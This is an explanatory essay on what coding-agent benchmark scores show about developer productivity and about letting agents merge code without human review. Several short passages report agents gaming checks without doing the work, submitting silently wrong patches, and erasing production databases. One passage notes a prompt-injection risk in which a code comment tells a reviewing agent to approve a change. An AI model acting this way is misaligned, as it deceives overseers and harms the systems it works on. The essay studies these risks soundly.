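| Agent A is as good as a developer | Developers and the agent doing the same work under comparable conditions, across all the duties of the job |
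| Developers work faster with Agent A | Similar tasks done with and without the agent, preferably with a coin toss deciding which |
| The score shows how good certain developers are | Several developers doing comparable work, so that their results can differ |
| A company that adopts Agent A becomes more productive | Finished output and costs at companies that adopt it and at similar ones that do not |

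### Why the human repair is not a human baseline

Every SWE-bench task comes with a patch that a person wrote, and these patches score 100% by construction because the benchmark builders kept only tasks whose patch passed. Agent A's 80% therefore does not show that it is 20 points worse than human developers. The human 100% leaves out developers who tried to fix a bug and gave up. METR's review also showed that maintainers would not necessarily merge all the human patches a second time.

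The person who wrote the patch also worked under different conditions from Agent A. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) studied 16 open-source developers who had worked on their repositories for five years on average and made about 1,500 commits each. A developer with that experience knows why the code looks as it does, can ask a colleague, and revises the patch after review. Agent A has none of these advantages, though it may have seen the patch in training.

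To get a human baseline, evaluators would have to give developers the same issue, snapshot, time limit and single attempt, and grade them with the same hidden tests. If the developers passed 70%, Agent A would have beaten them at repairing code without asking anyone questions or getting a second try, but few developers work under those conditions. The result would also depend on whether the developers already knew the project. A claim of "human-level" performance therefore has to specify which developers the agent was compared with.

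Even a comparison with a fair baseline would cover only part of the job. In the literature review *Beyond Code Generation*, Bhati (2026) observes that a benchmark usually starts with a well-formed task and ends when the hidden tests pass. A company's work starts earlier, with incomplete requirements, and continues through security review, deployment, monitoring and maintenance.

### Trials with and without AI

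Researchers can test directly whether AI makes developers faster by randomly assigning who uses it or when. The first such experiments used set tasks. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), researchers randomly assigned 95 freelance programmers to write a basic web server with or without GitHub Copilot. The Copilot group was 56% faster. In *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), Paradis, Grey and colleagues gave 96 Google engineers a more complex task and estimated that AI features cut the time by about 21%, with a wide confidence interval. Neither task required years of knowledge of one codebase.

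Cui, Demirer and colleagues instead ran three field experiments with 4,867 developers in their ordinary jobs. Those with an AI tool completed 26% more tasks, with a standard error of 10.3 points and a 95% interval of about 6% to 46%. But the number of completed tasks can also rise when people split the same work into smaller pieces.

Becker and colleagues, who work at METR, avoided this by fixing the tasks first. Between February and June 2025, their 16 developers listed real issues from their own repositories, which averaged more than a million lines of code. They forecast how long each issue would take with and without AI. Then a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on it. When they could, they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They were also free to use no AI at all. The outcome was:

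change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI disallowed) − 1

The developers completed 246 issues, 136 of them with AI allowed. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The raw difference was 34%, but the issues in the AI group happened to look slightly harder beforehand, and the 19% corrects for that. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted cuts of 39% and 38%.

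In screen recordings, the developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting for output, reviewing it, or idle. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five: overoptimism about AI, developers who already knew the code very well, large and complex repositories, unreliable output, and unwritten knowledge that the AI lacked. Several of these are specific to this setting, and the researchers warn against applying the result to unfamiliar code or small new projects.

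The tools have changed a great deal since then. METR (2026) reported on a second trial, which began in August 2025 and covered more than 800 tasks:

| Group | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 developers from the first | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

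The estimates moved towards a speed-up, but METR considers them unreliable. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so the keenest users stayed away. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also put people off. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them by hand. One developer avoided submitting issues that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it. All of this removes the cases where AI helps most, so METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than its estimates.

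TFD (2026) reanalysed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and found some support for this. The speed-up was 6% overall but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

Timing a task has also become harder, because some developers worked on something else while an agent ran and could not say how long each task had taken. METR is therefore considering shorter and better-paid experiments, fixed tasks, records of ordinary work, and trials in which each person uses AI for all tasks or none. The last option would stop people from holding back tasks, but it would make recruitment even harder.

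### How a score can rise while developers work no faster

In August 2025, just after METR measured its 19% slowdown, the best models were resolving 70% to 75% of SWE-bench Verified. METR's *Research Update* (2025) helps explain how both results could be true. METR gave an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 issues from two of the trial's repositories, and the agent passed the developers' own tests 38% of the time. METR then reviewed 15 of its patches by hand, including four that had passed those tests, and judged none ready to merge. All four passing patches lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation.

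METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to bring a patch up to standard, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. That implies about 48 minutes for the failed ones. The same issues had taken the maintainers 1.3 hours, or 78 minutes, from scratch. If a developer always repairs the agent's patch, the time per issue is:

time = *h* + *p* × 26 + (1 − *p*) × 48

Here *p* is the share of patches that pass, and *h* is the time in minutes that the developer spends instructing the agent, waiting for it and reading its patch. With *p* at 38%, the total is *h* + 39.6 minutes. With *p* at 80%, it is *h* + 30.4 minutes. The score more than doubles, but the developer saves only about nine minutes. If the better agent writes longer patches that take about nine more minutes to read, the saving disappears.

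METR calls its repair times very rough, and they come from one old model and two projects with high standards. The calculation also assumes that a passing patch from a better agent needs as much repair as one from a worse agent. The better agent's patch may well need less, but the resolve rate doesn't measure repair time.

No benchmark measures the handling time *h*, which is real work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found four kinds of this work: setting limits before the agent starts, planning with it, watching it run, and reviewing the result. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as the researchers do. Some developers saved time by treating passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. This reduces *h* but brings back the risk of incorrect patches that pass the tests.

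Time per task can also understate the benefit. A developer who takes as long as before on each issue still gets more done by running three agents on different issues at once.

### Scores and the quality of particular developers

Suppose Agent A resolves 90% of the issues from one project and 60% of those from another. This gap does not show that the first project's developers write clearer code or are easier to replace, because it could equally come from better-written issues, looser tests, or repairs that the model has memorised. BulkPR-Bench and Trace2Eval explicitly rule out using their scores to judge developers.

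The score also doesn't show how well a particular developer would do with the agent. For *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) watched 13 experienced developers at work and surveyed 99 others. All 13 controlled the design, the implementation or both, for instance by writing the plan themselves or checking every change. The survey respondents said they had to modify the agent's code about half the time. The code from such a session depends on the developer's skill as well as on the agent.

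Identifying who benefits requires data about people, and findings so far differ. Cui and colleagues found larger gains among less experienced developers. A later study of one software company found no significant difference in gains between four levels of engineer, while managers, many of whom had written little code before, gained the most.

Agents may even make a developer's own code weaker evidence of their ability. Ye (2025), in *Task Efficiency and Signaling in the Age of GenAI*, studied open-source projects of listed US companies around the launch of GitHub Copilot. Senior developers became more productive, while juniors created more valuable projects. In Ye's interpretation, juniors moved to creative work because routine code told employers less about their ability once AI could write it.

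### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies managers and engineers at a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests per engineer, within twelve months. The company paid for unlimited use of Cursor and Claude Code. He and colleagues obtained the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, from January 2024 to April 2026.

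The company reached its target in the tenth month. Developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. Merged pull requests per engineer, the official measure, rose by a factor of 2.31.

Some of this growth might have happened without AI. To estimate how much AI added, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. If a new user goes from 20 pull requests to 26 while the others go from 20 to 22, the estimated effect is 1.30 / 1.10, or 18%. By this method, output rose about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing with use, to 1.46 times the earlier level by April 2026. Two other statistical methods put the average effect at only about 14% and 18%, and neither was statistically significant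 at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods attribute too much of the growth in early 2026 to general trends over time rather than to AI. They are more confident that AI raised output than about how much it did.

There is little sign that people split their work into more pieces, although a target like this gives them a reason to. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and features and bug fixes increased faster than pull requests overall. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. Starting to use AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, compared with a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones.

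The gain came with higher spending and more work for reviewers. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose by a factor of 1.7, so each pull request cost more than ten times as much in AI use. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review grew from 19% to 84%.

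This had no visible effect on quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these coarse measures miss outages and hard-to-maintain code.

The change in review was milder at other organisations. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers open-source AI projects at 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few very active contributors caused it.

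He and colleagues regard their company as close to a best case and their estimates as an upper bound for the industry. The estimates also don't cover what happens after a pull request is merged, so they don't show whether a company with twice as many merged pull requests has better products, more customers or lower costs.

### From written code to software that people use

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the work further. They combined public GitHub activity with Microsoft's records of AI use for more than 100,000 developers, and matched each person who adopted a tool with a similarly active person from the same week a year earlier. They looked at three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone until they finish. Each generation added to the number of commits, with cumulative gains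 of 40%, 140% and 180%. The effect of all three together shrinks at almost every step from code to finished software:

| Measure | Level after adoption, where 1 is no change |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files edited | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Repositories worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. How far one can replace the other depends on a number called the elasticity of substitution. They estimate it at 0.25, which is low. If code and human effort have equal weight and both start at 1, this gives:

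output = (0.5 × code⁻³ + 0.5 × effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%. Unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. This example assumes equal weights, but any positive weight on human effort caps the gain.

Human effort enters at several points, starting with deciding what to build. Eleven of the 13 developers whom Huang and colleagues observed wrote or revised a plan before the agent implemented anything, and the survey respondents found agents suitable for straightforward, well-described tasks but not for complex ones. None of these studies measured how much of the saved time goes into writing better descriptions.

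The change then goes to review, where the software company's queue grew. According to Bhati, the author of a change at Google also spends about 60 minutes on it between sending it for review and submitting it. Bhati cites a 2025 survey by DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, in which organisations that used more AI delivered more changes but less stable software. This association doesn't show that AI caused the instability.

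The last limit is demand. Demirer and colleagues counted new applications in the Apple, Google Play and Chrome stores and on SourceForge. More have appeared since mid-2025, particularly in the Apple and Chrome stores, but total use of new applications in their first three months has not risen in any of the four, and a larger share have almost no users. The data cannot show whether the additional applications are poor or people need longer to discover them.

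Some of the gap between the increase in code and the increase in releases probably comes from inflated counts of lines and commits, since agents can write longer code for the same function or save their work in smaller steps. Releases are an imperfect measure too, because a project that publishes monthly will publish twelve versions a year however much each one contains. Even so, a 30% increase in releases is substantial. The study leaves out software that companies build for their own use, so it doesn't show what a bank or a hospital would gain.

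### Whether a higher score predicts a more useful agent

The score is still relevant to productivity. An agent that fails nearly every task can't save anyone much time, and in the repair-time calculation above, a higher pass rate always helps if nothing else changes. The measured effects have also grown while scores were rising. Demirer and colleagues find that the gains track the timing of major model launches. METR's estimates moved from a 19% slowdown for the original 16 developers to an 18% speed-up for the ten who returned.

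Reports from inside the AI companies point the same way, but they are weaker evidence. O'Reilly reports that Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers in late 2025 and that they put their productivity gain at 50%. METR's first group of developers also reported a gain, even though AI was slowing them down.

Between 2022 and 2026, models improved, harnesses changed from autocomplete to agents, and developers learned to use them. Because these changes happened together, their effects are hard to separate. He et al. tried to separate the effect of three model releases from that of growing use, and could not. When they added a made-up release in August 2025, a month with no launch, it seemed to raise output as much as the real ones.

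None of these trials and field studies measured productivity with several agents and compared the results with the agents' benchmark scores, though such a study may exist. CodeReviewBench comes closest, with a comparison of eleven code-review tools, but it counted useful suggestions rather than finished work.

The company in the example could run a small version by tossing a coin to decide whether a developer uses Agent A or Agent B on each issue. Nobody would have to work without AI, which would remove METR's main problem with recruitment. The trial would not show how much either agent helps compared with using none, but a buyer who has already decided to use one doesn't need to know that.

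A trial comparing two agents at one company would have to be large. METR's trial used 246 tasks, and its interval extended about 18 points on either side of the estimate. Narrowing that to 5 points would take about 14 times as many tasks, or 3,400, if the results varied as much. Agent B's two-point lead on the benchmark is unlikely to produce a difference in working time that one company could detect. A trial of two agents also shows only which is more useful at that company. To learn whether benchmark scores predict usefulness in general, researchers would need to test many agents, because each agent contributes one score to the comparison, however many developers use it.

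## From benchmark scores to unattended production deployment

Even if Agent A makes developers more productive, people still have to review its changes. The most ambitious of the seven claims is that a company could avoid this work by letting Agent A merge changes to production without human review. Monperrus (2026) argues in *The End of Code Review* that skipping human review is already reasonable for most changes, and treats SWE-bench results as the most direct evidence of what coding agents can do.

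### The argument for removing human review

The argument needs four premises:

1. Agents solve most software tasks. Monperrus cites resolve rates above 80% on SWE-bench.
2. The benchmark's tasks resemble real work, because they come from real issues in popular Python projects.
3. Automated checks catch most of the remaining faults. A reviewing agent can take in the whole file, the tests and the project's history, run the program, and repair what it finds.
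4. Human review adds little for its cost. Developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on it, and changes often wait more than a day. Studies at Microsoft found that reviewers mostly comment on style and small improvements and seldom catch deep logical errors.

Monperrus thinks human review works even less well on agents' code. Agents produce a lot of plausible-looking code, and reviewers approve it because it reads well and the tests pass. If agents keep writing faster and people don't review faster, the review queue grows until review becomes a formality.

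The paper's conclusion is narrower than its title. Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture, and regulated code for which a named person is legally accountable. People would also step in when a reviewing agent is unsure. For ordinary features, bug fixes, dependency updates and refactoring, an agent's approval would be enough. The paper draws on existing studies and contains no new experiment.

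Flawed tests, memorized solutions, and tasks that leave out much of a developer's job weaken the evidence for the first two premises. Even if both premises hold and 80% of Agent A's changes at the company are sound, the case for unattended merging depends on how many of the unsound changes the checks stop, and how many of those they miss a person would have noticed.

### How many faulty changes get through

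Say Agent A attempts 200 changes, of which 160 are sound and 40 are faulty. The automated checks stop 70% of the faulty ones, or 28, and none of the sound ones. The company merges the other 172:

faulty share of merged changes = 12 / (160 + 12) ≈ 7%

The checks have cut the share of faulty changes from 20% to 7%, but 12 faulty changes still reach production for every 200 attempted. To bring the share down to 1%, the checks would have to stop 96% of faulty changes, or Agent A would have to get about 97% of its changes right with the same checks.

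The 70% is invented, and a company would have to measure its own figure, for example by planting known faults and counting how many its checks catch. It can't use a figure from SWE-bench, because those tests came with the original repairs and a new request has no such tests yet. Existing tests can miss a great deal, and every unsafe merge in BulkPR-Bench had passed the public tests.

Agents may also satisfy a check without doing the work. Bhati reports that agents showed this kind of behaviour in 13.8% of runs on SWE-Marathon, a benchmark of very long tasks.

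Checks also block some correct changes. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) examines language models that reject correct code, and warns that more elaborate instructions can make them more likely to do so. If the checks wrongly blocked 10% of the correct changes, the company would merge 144 correct changes and the same 12 faulty ones. The faulty share of merged changes would rise to 7.7%, and someone would have to recover the 16 correct changes that were blocked.

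A second check helps only if it catches faults the first one misses. If it also stopped 70% of faulty changes, independently of the first, three or four of the 40 faulty changes would get through. If it missed exactly the same faults as the first, all 12 that passed the first check would still get through.

### Rare and severe failures

A resolve rate doesn't distinguish harmless failures from destructive ones. Suppose Agent C fails 100 of 500 tasks and each failure takes an hour to undo. Agent D fails 50, and 49 of those also take an hour each, but the other wipes a database and takes 2,000 hours to undo. Agent D has the higher resolve rate, 90% against 80%, but its failures take about twenty times as long to undo in total.

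If Agent A does nothing destructive in 500 independent tests, the company using it can conclude with 95% confidence only that its rate of severe failures is below about 0.6%. If the true rate is *r*, the chance of seeing no severe failures in 500 tests is (1 − *r*)⁵⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *r* is about 0.6%. If the company merges 1,000 changes a month, a rate just under that limit would still mean about six severe failures a month.

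The number of clean tests needed for a stricter limit is roughly:

*n* ≈ 3 / *r*

For a limit of 1 in 10,000, the company needs about 30,000 tests without a severe failure. If one severe failure occurs, it needs about 47,000 tests in total.

Agent A's benchmark run doesn't support even the 0.6% figure, because the calculation assumes that the tests resemble production work and that a severe failure would show up if it happened. A benchmark container has no customer records, so an agent that would delete them in production can't do so in the test.

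Agents with access to live systems have done this sort of damage. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite database erasures by an agent from Replit, a coding-tool company, as an example of a large production incident. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* discusses a database incident in which the main data and the data needed for recovery were exposed to the same failure. Its author, Jarmak, points out that a warning in the agent's instructions doesn't reduce its ability to do harm. Such an incident counts against a benchmark only if somebody relied on the score when giving the agent access. But it shows that the damage depends heavily on what the agent can reach, which a resolve rate doesn't measure.

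### Failures that look like successes

Unattended merging would be much safer if agents detected their own failures and requested help. Mehta measured how often they fail without any outward sign. A task counted as a "silent semantic failure" if all five runs submitted a patch and none of the patches worked. Such tasks accounted for 68% of GPT-5's failed runs and 40% of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's, but only 16% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's, partly because Gemini often failed without submitting anything, which a company would notice.

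In one task from Astropy, adding a certain kind of array to a table changed the array's type without warning. The correct fix was to remove the conversion. In all five runs, Claude kept the conversion and added a warning, and GPT-5 misread the request in the same way. Someone who ran the agent several times and trusted the most common answer would have merged the wrong fix with extra confidence.

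Mehta also tried two remedies. Telling the agent to state its understanding of the bug before editing moved Claude's resolve rate from 65.2% to 64.8% and GPT-5's from 44.4% to 46.0%. Telling GPT-5 to write a failing test first resulted in a resolve rate of 44.0%, although the number of tasks with silent failures fell from 19 to 16. Newer models may behave better, and Mehta tried only one simple harness. A company can run the same test on its own agent by repeating tasks and checking which of the agent's submissions work.

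### Agents that review other agents' code

Monperrus accepts that a reviewing agent may miss the same faults that the writing agent tends to introduce. The proposed remedies include requiring several agents, possibly built on different models, to agree before a change goes through. This works to the extent that the models make different mistakes.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 language models, mostly on multiple-choice tests. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered wrongly, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made more similar errors. Mehta's results suggest that something similar happens with code. The reported overlap implies that Meta's Llama 4 failed silently on about 17 of the 19 tasks where GPT-5 did. Llama 4 failed silently so often that chance alone would produce an overlap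 of 12 or 13 tasks, so the excess is modest.

Models that share their training can also pass along each other's errors. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes a study of chip-design code in which a second agent accepted the first one's mistakes because both had been trained on the same kind of data. The same paper reports that tests written by language models reflected the models' own error patterns and did not check for many mistakes that people make. This second finding is less worrying for code written by agents, because its faults may well be the kind that such tests cover.

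Direct measurements of review agents are not encouraging so far. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) tests them on code with known defects and measures how many they find and how useful their comments are. The best systems caught about a third of the defects. Google's Gemini Code Assist made useful comments 78.0% of the time but found only 8.1% of the defects, so a team that judged it by its comments would greatly overestimate how many defects it catches. If a check stopped only a third of faulty changes, about 27 of Agent A's 40 would get through, and 14% of merged changes would be faulty.

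The benchmark paper concludes that review agents should assist people rather than decide what gets merged. Its test probably understates what such agents can do, since two of the three set-ups could not run code or use tools. A language model also wrote the reference comments and screened the defects. However, the models in the BOBA-Bench study were barely better than chance at judging finished implementations.

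Shakhabov (2026), in *Autonomous Code Review*, tested whether a review by a rival company's model changes the outcome. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 took turns as author and reviewer on 12 old GitHub issues. The reviewer commented on the patch, and the author could then revise it. Of the 40 runs that finished, four passed the hidden tests before the review, and only the same four passed after it.

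This is weak evidence against agent review. For nine of the 12 issues, the author received only the title, so it may have had no chance of meeting the requirements. The reviewer had a single turn and no tools. By the same arithmetic as before, 36 failures without a rescue are compatible with a true rescue rate of up to 8% if the runs were independent. They were repeated attempts at the same few issues, so the true rate could be higher still. Shakhabov warns against concluding either that agent review is useless or that pull requests are obsolete.

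Agent reviewers also bring a risk that human reviewers don't. Somebody could hide an instruction in a code comment telling the reviewing agent to approve the change. Monperrus concedes that no defence fully solves this.

Checks that don't use a language model at least fail in different ways from those that do. Bhati describes how GitHub now checks changes from outside coding agents with tools that look for security flaws, known faults in dependencies, and leaked passwords and keys. These tools can stop well-understood dangers, but they can't check whether a patch does what the user asked.

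### What a person would have caught

Much human review is as shallow as Monperrus says. In one large repository at the web-hosting company Vercel, people approved more than half of the pull requests without a comment, and 18% within five minutes, according to *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* (Phamous, Taylor and Dodds, 2026). Some of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed checked the agent's plan instead of its code, or skimmed the result for anything odd. They found the code hard to review because they hadn't written it, and they had to reread it after each repair. At the software company that doubled its output, human review became much rarer without a visible effect on quality.

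Careful human reviewers do catch problems that tests miss, though. Maintainers in METR's study rejected about half of the patches that had passed the tests, and not only over style. Because they were reviewing for a study, their verdicts don't show how much a hurried reviewer would catch in everyday work.

An approval without comments doesn't prove that the review was worthless either, because the reviewer may have read the code and found nothing wrong. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) notes that review also encourages code authors to keep their standards up because they know colleagues will look at the change. It is unclear whether the prospect of review has the same effect on an agent.

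To establish the fourth premise, someone would have to give the same faulty changes to human reviewers and to agents, and show that people catch almost nothing the agents miss. Monperrus cites studies of each kind of reviewer but no such comparison. Monperrus also calls agent reviews "deterministic", meaning that the same input always gives the same verdict, but repeated runs of the same model often differ.

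The economic part of the argument is stronger, at least for some changes. Suppose 7% of the changes that pass the checks are faulty, a reviewer catches half of those, and each review takes 20 minutes. Review pays for itself when the average fault costs more than:

20 minutes / (0.07 × 0.5) ≈ 570 minutes

That is about nine and a half hours. A wrong colour on an internal page is far less serious than losing that much time, so reviewing every such change by hand is wasteful. A fault in the payment system can easily be more serious. Monperrus' proposal to divide changes by risk therefore makes sense, but the company then depends on whatever sorts the changes, and a resolve rate doesn't measure how well it sorts them.

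### What happened to agents' code after merging

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) covers 37,623 pull requests from public GitHub repositories between December 2024 and July 2025. Five agents opened 33,596 of them, and people opened the other 4,027. For merged pull requests, Kraishan looked for signs in the next 90 days that the project had reverted, or undone, the change.

| Author | Share of pull requests merged | Share of merged changes reverted |
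|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 83% | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 59% | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 65% | 11.4% |
| People | 76% | 11.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 43% | 12.5% |
| Devin | 54% | 14.5% |

Projects reverted Codex's changes about half as often as people's, and Devin's somewhat more often than people's. Revert rates for the other three agents did not differ significantly from the rate for people. Agents' changes were also less likely than people's to contain a suspicious security pattern, such as a password written into the code (2.9% versus 4.6%).

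The revert rates cover only changes that projects decided to merge. Projects rejected or left open more than a quarter of the agents' pull requests, and nobody knows how those would have performed. The study therefore describes agents' code after projects had chosen what to merge, a step that unattended merging would remove.

The records only partly show how much review the merged changes received. Kraishan had review records for 51.2% of Copilot's pull requests but only 5.4% of Codex's. Codex had the fewest review records and also the fewest reverts, which could support Monperrus's view. But developers choose which agent to use for each task, and may have given Codex easier ones. People can also read and merge a change without leaving a record, and a project that checks changes less closely before merging may notice fewer faults afterwards.

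The revert counts are also approximate. Kraishan searched for commit messages that mentioned a revert among the commits to each pull request's most-changed file. This search misses faulty code that someone rewrote without mentioning a revert, and it may count reverts of other changes to the same file.

### Companies that merge changes without review

Several companies have published accounts of merging changes that no person has reviewed, and Vercel's is unusually detailed. A language model labels each pull request as high or low risk from its title, description and code. Changes to authentication, payments, data integrity, security and infrastructure count as high risk and need a person's approval. Styling, documentation, tests and refactoring usually count as low risk, and a Vercel agent approves them. Two fixed rules override the model. A pull request that changes 100 or more files is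 always high risk, and people always review changes to certain protected parts of the code.

Vercel introduced this in three stages. For about three weeks, the model labelled pull requests without affecting them while the team corrected the model's instructions. Engineers then saw the labels and could dispute them. The agent began to approve changes only after that. The team decided in advance to stop if the revert rate or the number of rollbacks (returns to an earlier version of the live site) rose above three times its normal level.

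In the trial, the company reverted none of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped review and two of the 513 that people had reviewed. Both reverts would fall in the reviewed group by chance about one time in five. Engineers also chose which changes to have reviewed, so those may have been the trickier ones. Phamous and colleagues put the upper limit on the revert rate for unreviewed changes at 0.6%. The trial is good evidence about reverts of stylesheets and documentation, but 671 changes are far too few to rule out a disaster that happens once in 10,000 changes.

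The model labels 92% of security changes and 93% of data-integrity changes as high risk, so the remaining 8% and 7% could go through as low risk unless another rule stops them. It also defaults to low risk when it finds no evidence of danger in the code, even though the team says it prefers to err toward false alarms. The only rollback linked to an incident followed a mistake by a human reviewer, who approved a change that the model had flagged.

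Meta's system, RADAR, works on a much larger scale. It has merged more than 331,000 changes, though people or simple scripts wrote some of them. A statistical model estimates how likely each change is to cause a production incident. If the risk is low enough, the change goes to a language model, which may approve it only if the model gives a confidence score of at least 8 out of 10 and assigns every edit to a category that Meta considers safe, such as removing unused code.

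Meta also sets conditions for each kind of agent task. A kind of task qualifies only after 60 days without a production incident, with few reverts, few human rejections, and a minimum number of merged changes. Each kind has a daily limit, and Meta can block it permanently after an incident.

Adams and colleagues report that RADAR's changes are reverted a third as often as other changes and cause production incidents a fiftieth as often. These ratios are weak evidence about the effect of skipping human review, because RADAR accepts only changes that already looked safe. In an example the researchers give, the risk model flags 10% of changes, including 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% would cause incidents at about a thirteenth of the flagged group's rate, even before automated review. A fairer test would compare similar low-risk changes with and without human review, as Vercel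 tried to do.

In another favourable account, *AI is approving our pull requests*, the software company Intercom says that more than 19% of its pull requests go through without a human reviewer and that downtime from faulty code changes has fallen by 35%. Intercom was changing much else about how it worked in the same period, so the fall in downtime can't be credited to automatic approval.

All three accounts come from the companies themselves, which have reason to present their decisions favorably. Still, they offer more relevant evidence than a public benchmark could. Vercel's account doesn't mention a coding-benchmark score, and Meta's conditions depend on how each kind of task has performed at Meta.

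### What would support limited autonomy

Suppose the company wants Agent A to merge changes on its own only when they remove unused code. The company first has to specify exactly which changes qualify and which parts of the code are off limits, because success with one kind of action is weak evidence of success with another. As Jarmak puts it, hundreds of clean service restarts don't show that an agent can safely replace passwords and keys.

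The company can then give Agent A old examples from its own repositories, including some where code looks unused but isn't and the right answer is to leave it alone. Next, it can do a shadow run on new requests while people still make the real decisions. The company should record what people correct as well as what they approve. Jarmak gives the example of a reviewer who approves every database query an agent writes, but only after correcting which system the query will run on. The approval rate is 100%, but without the reviewer the agent would repeat a serious error every time.

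If Agent A proposes 40 such removals a week, the company needs about seven and a half weeks to collect 300 cases. If none has a serious fault, the rate is probably below 1%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would require 30,000 cases without a serious fault, which would take more than 14 years to collect. Meta's system handles more than 25,000 changes a day, but few companies handle nearly that many. Jarmak concludes that where severe failures are too rare to measure, even a clean record for an action can't justify giving it more autonomy.

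So the company also has to limit the damage a failure can do. Agent A doesn't need access to customer data or backups to remove unused code, so it shouldn't have that access. Staged release sends each change to a small share of servers first, and an automatic rollback restores the old version if errors rise. Together, they can reduce an outage for everyone to a few minutes of trouble for a few users. A rollback can't recall a leaked password or restore data that has no backup. Jarmak would permanently require human approval for actions that can't be undone and could do great harm.

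These safeguards need testing too. Jarmak built a queue that was supposed to hold certain agent actions until a person approved them, and later found that some scripts bypassed it when a required component was missing. In a safe environment, the company should submit a bad change and switch off a check to see whether anything stops the merge.

Once Agent A merges changes on its own, the company will hear only about faults that cause visible trouble, so people should still review a random sample of merged changes, including those that passed every check. The company should also decide beforehand, as Vercel did, what result would end unattended merging.

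The record also applies only to the configuration that produced it. The software company Ona has approved low-risk changes automatically since March 2026. Stark writes that replacing the AI model there counts as a material change to the policy and needs a senior manager's approval. By the same reasoning, Agent A should go back to the shadow run if it gets a new model or harness, even if the new version scores higher on the benchmark.
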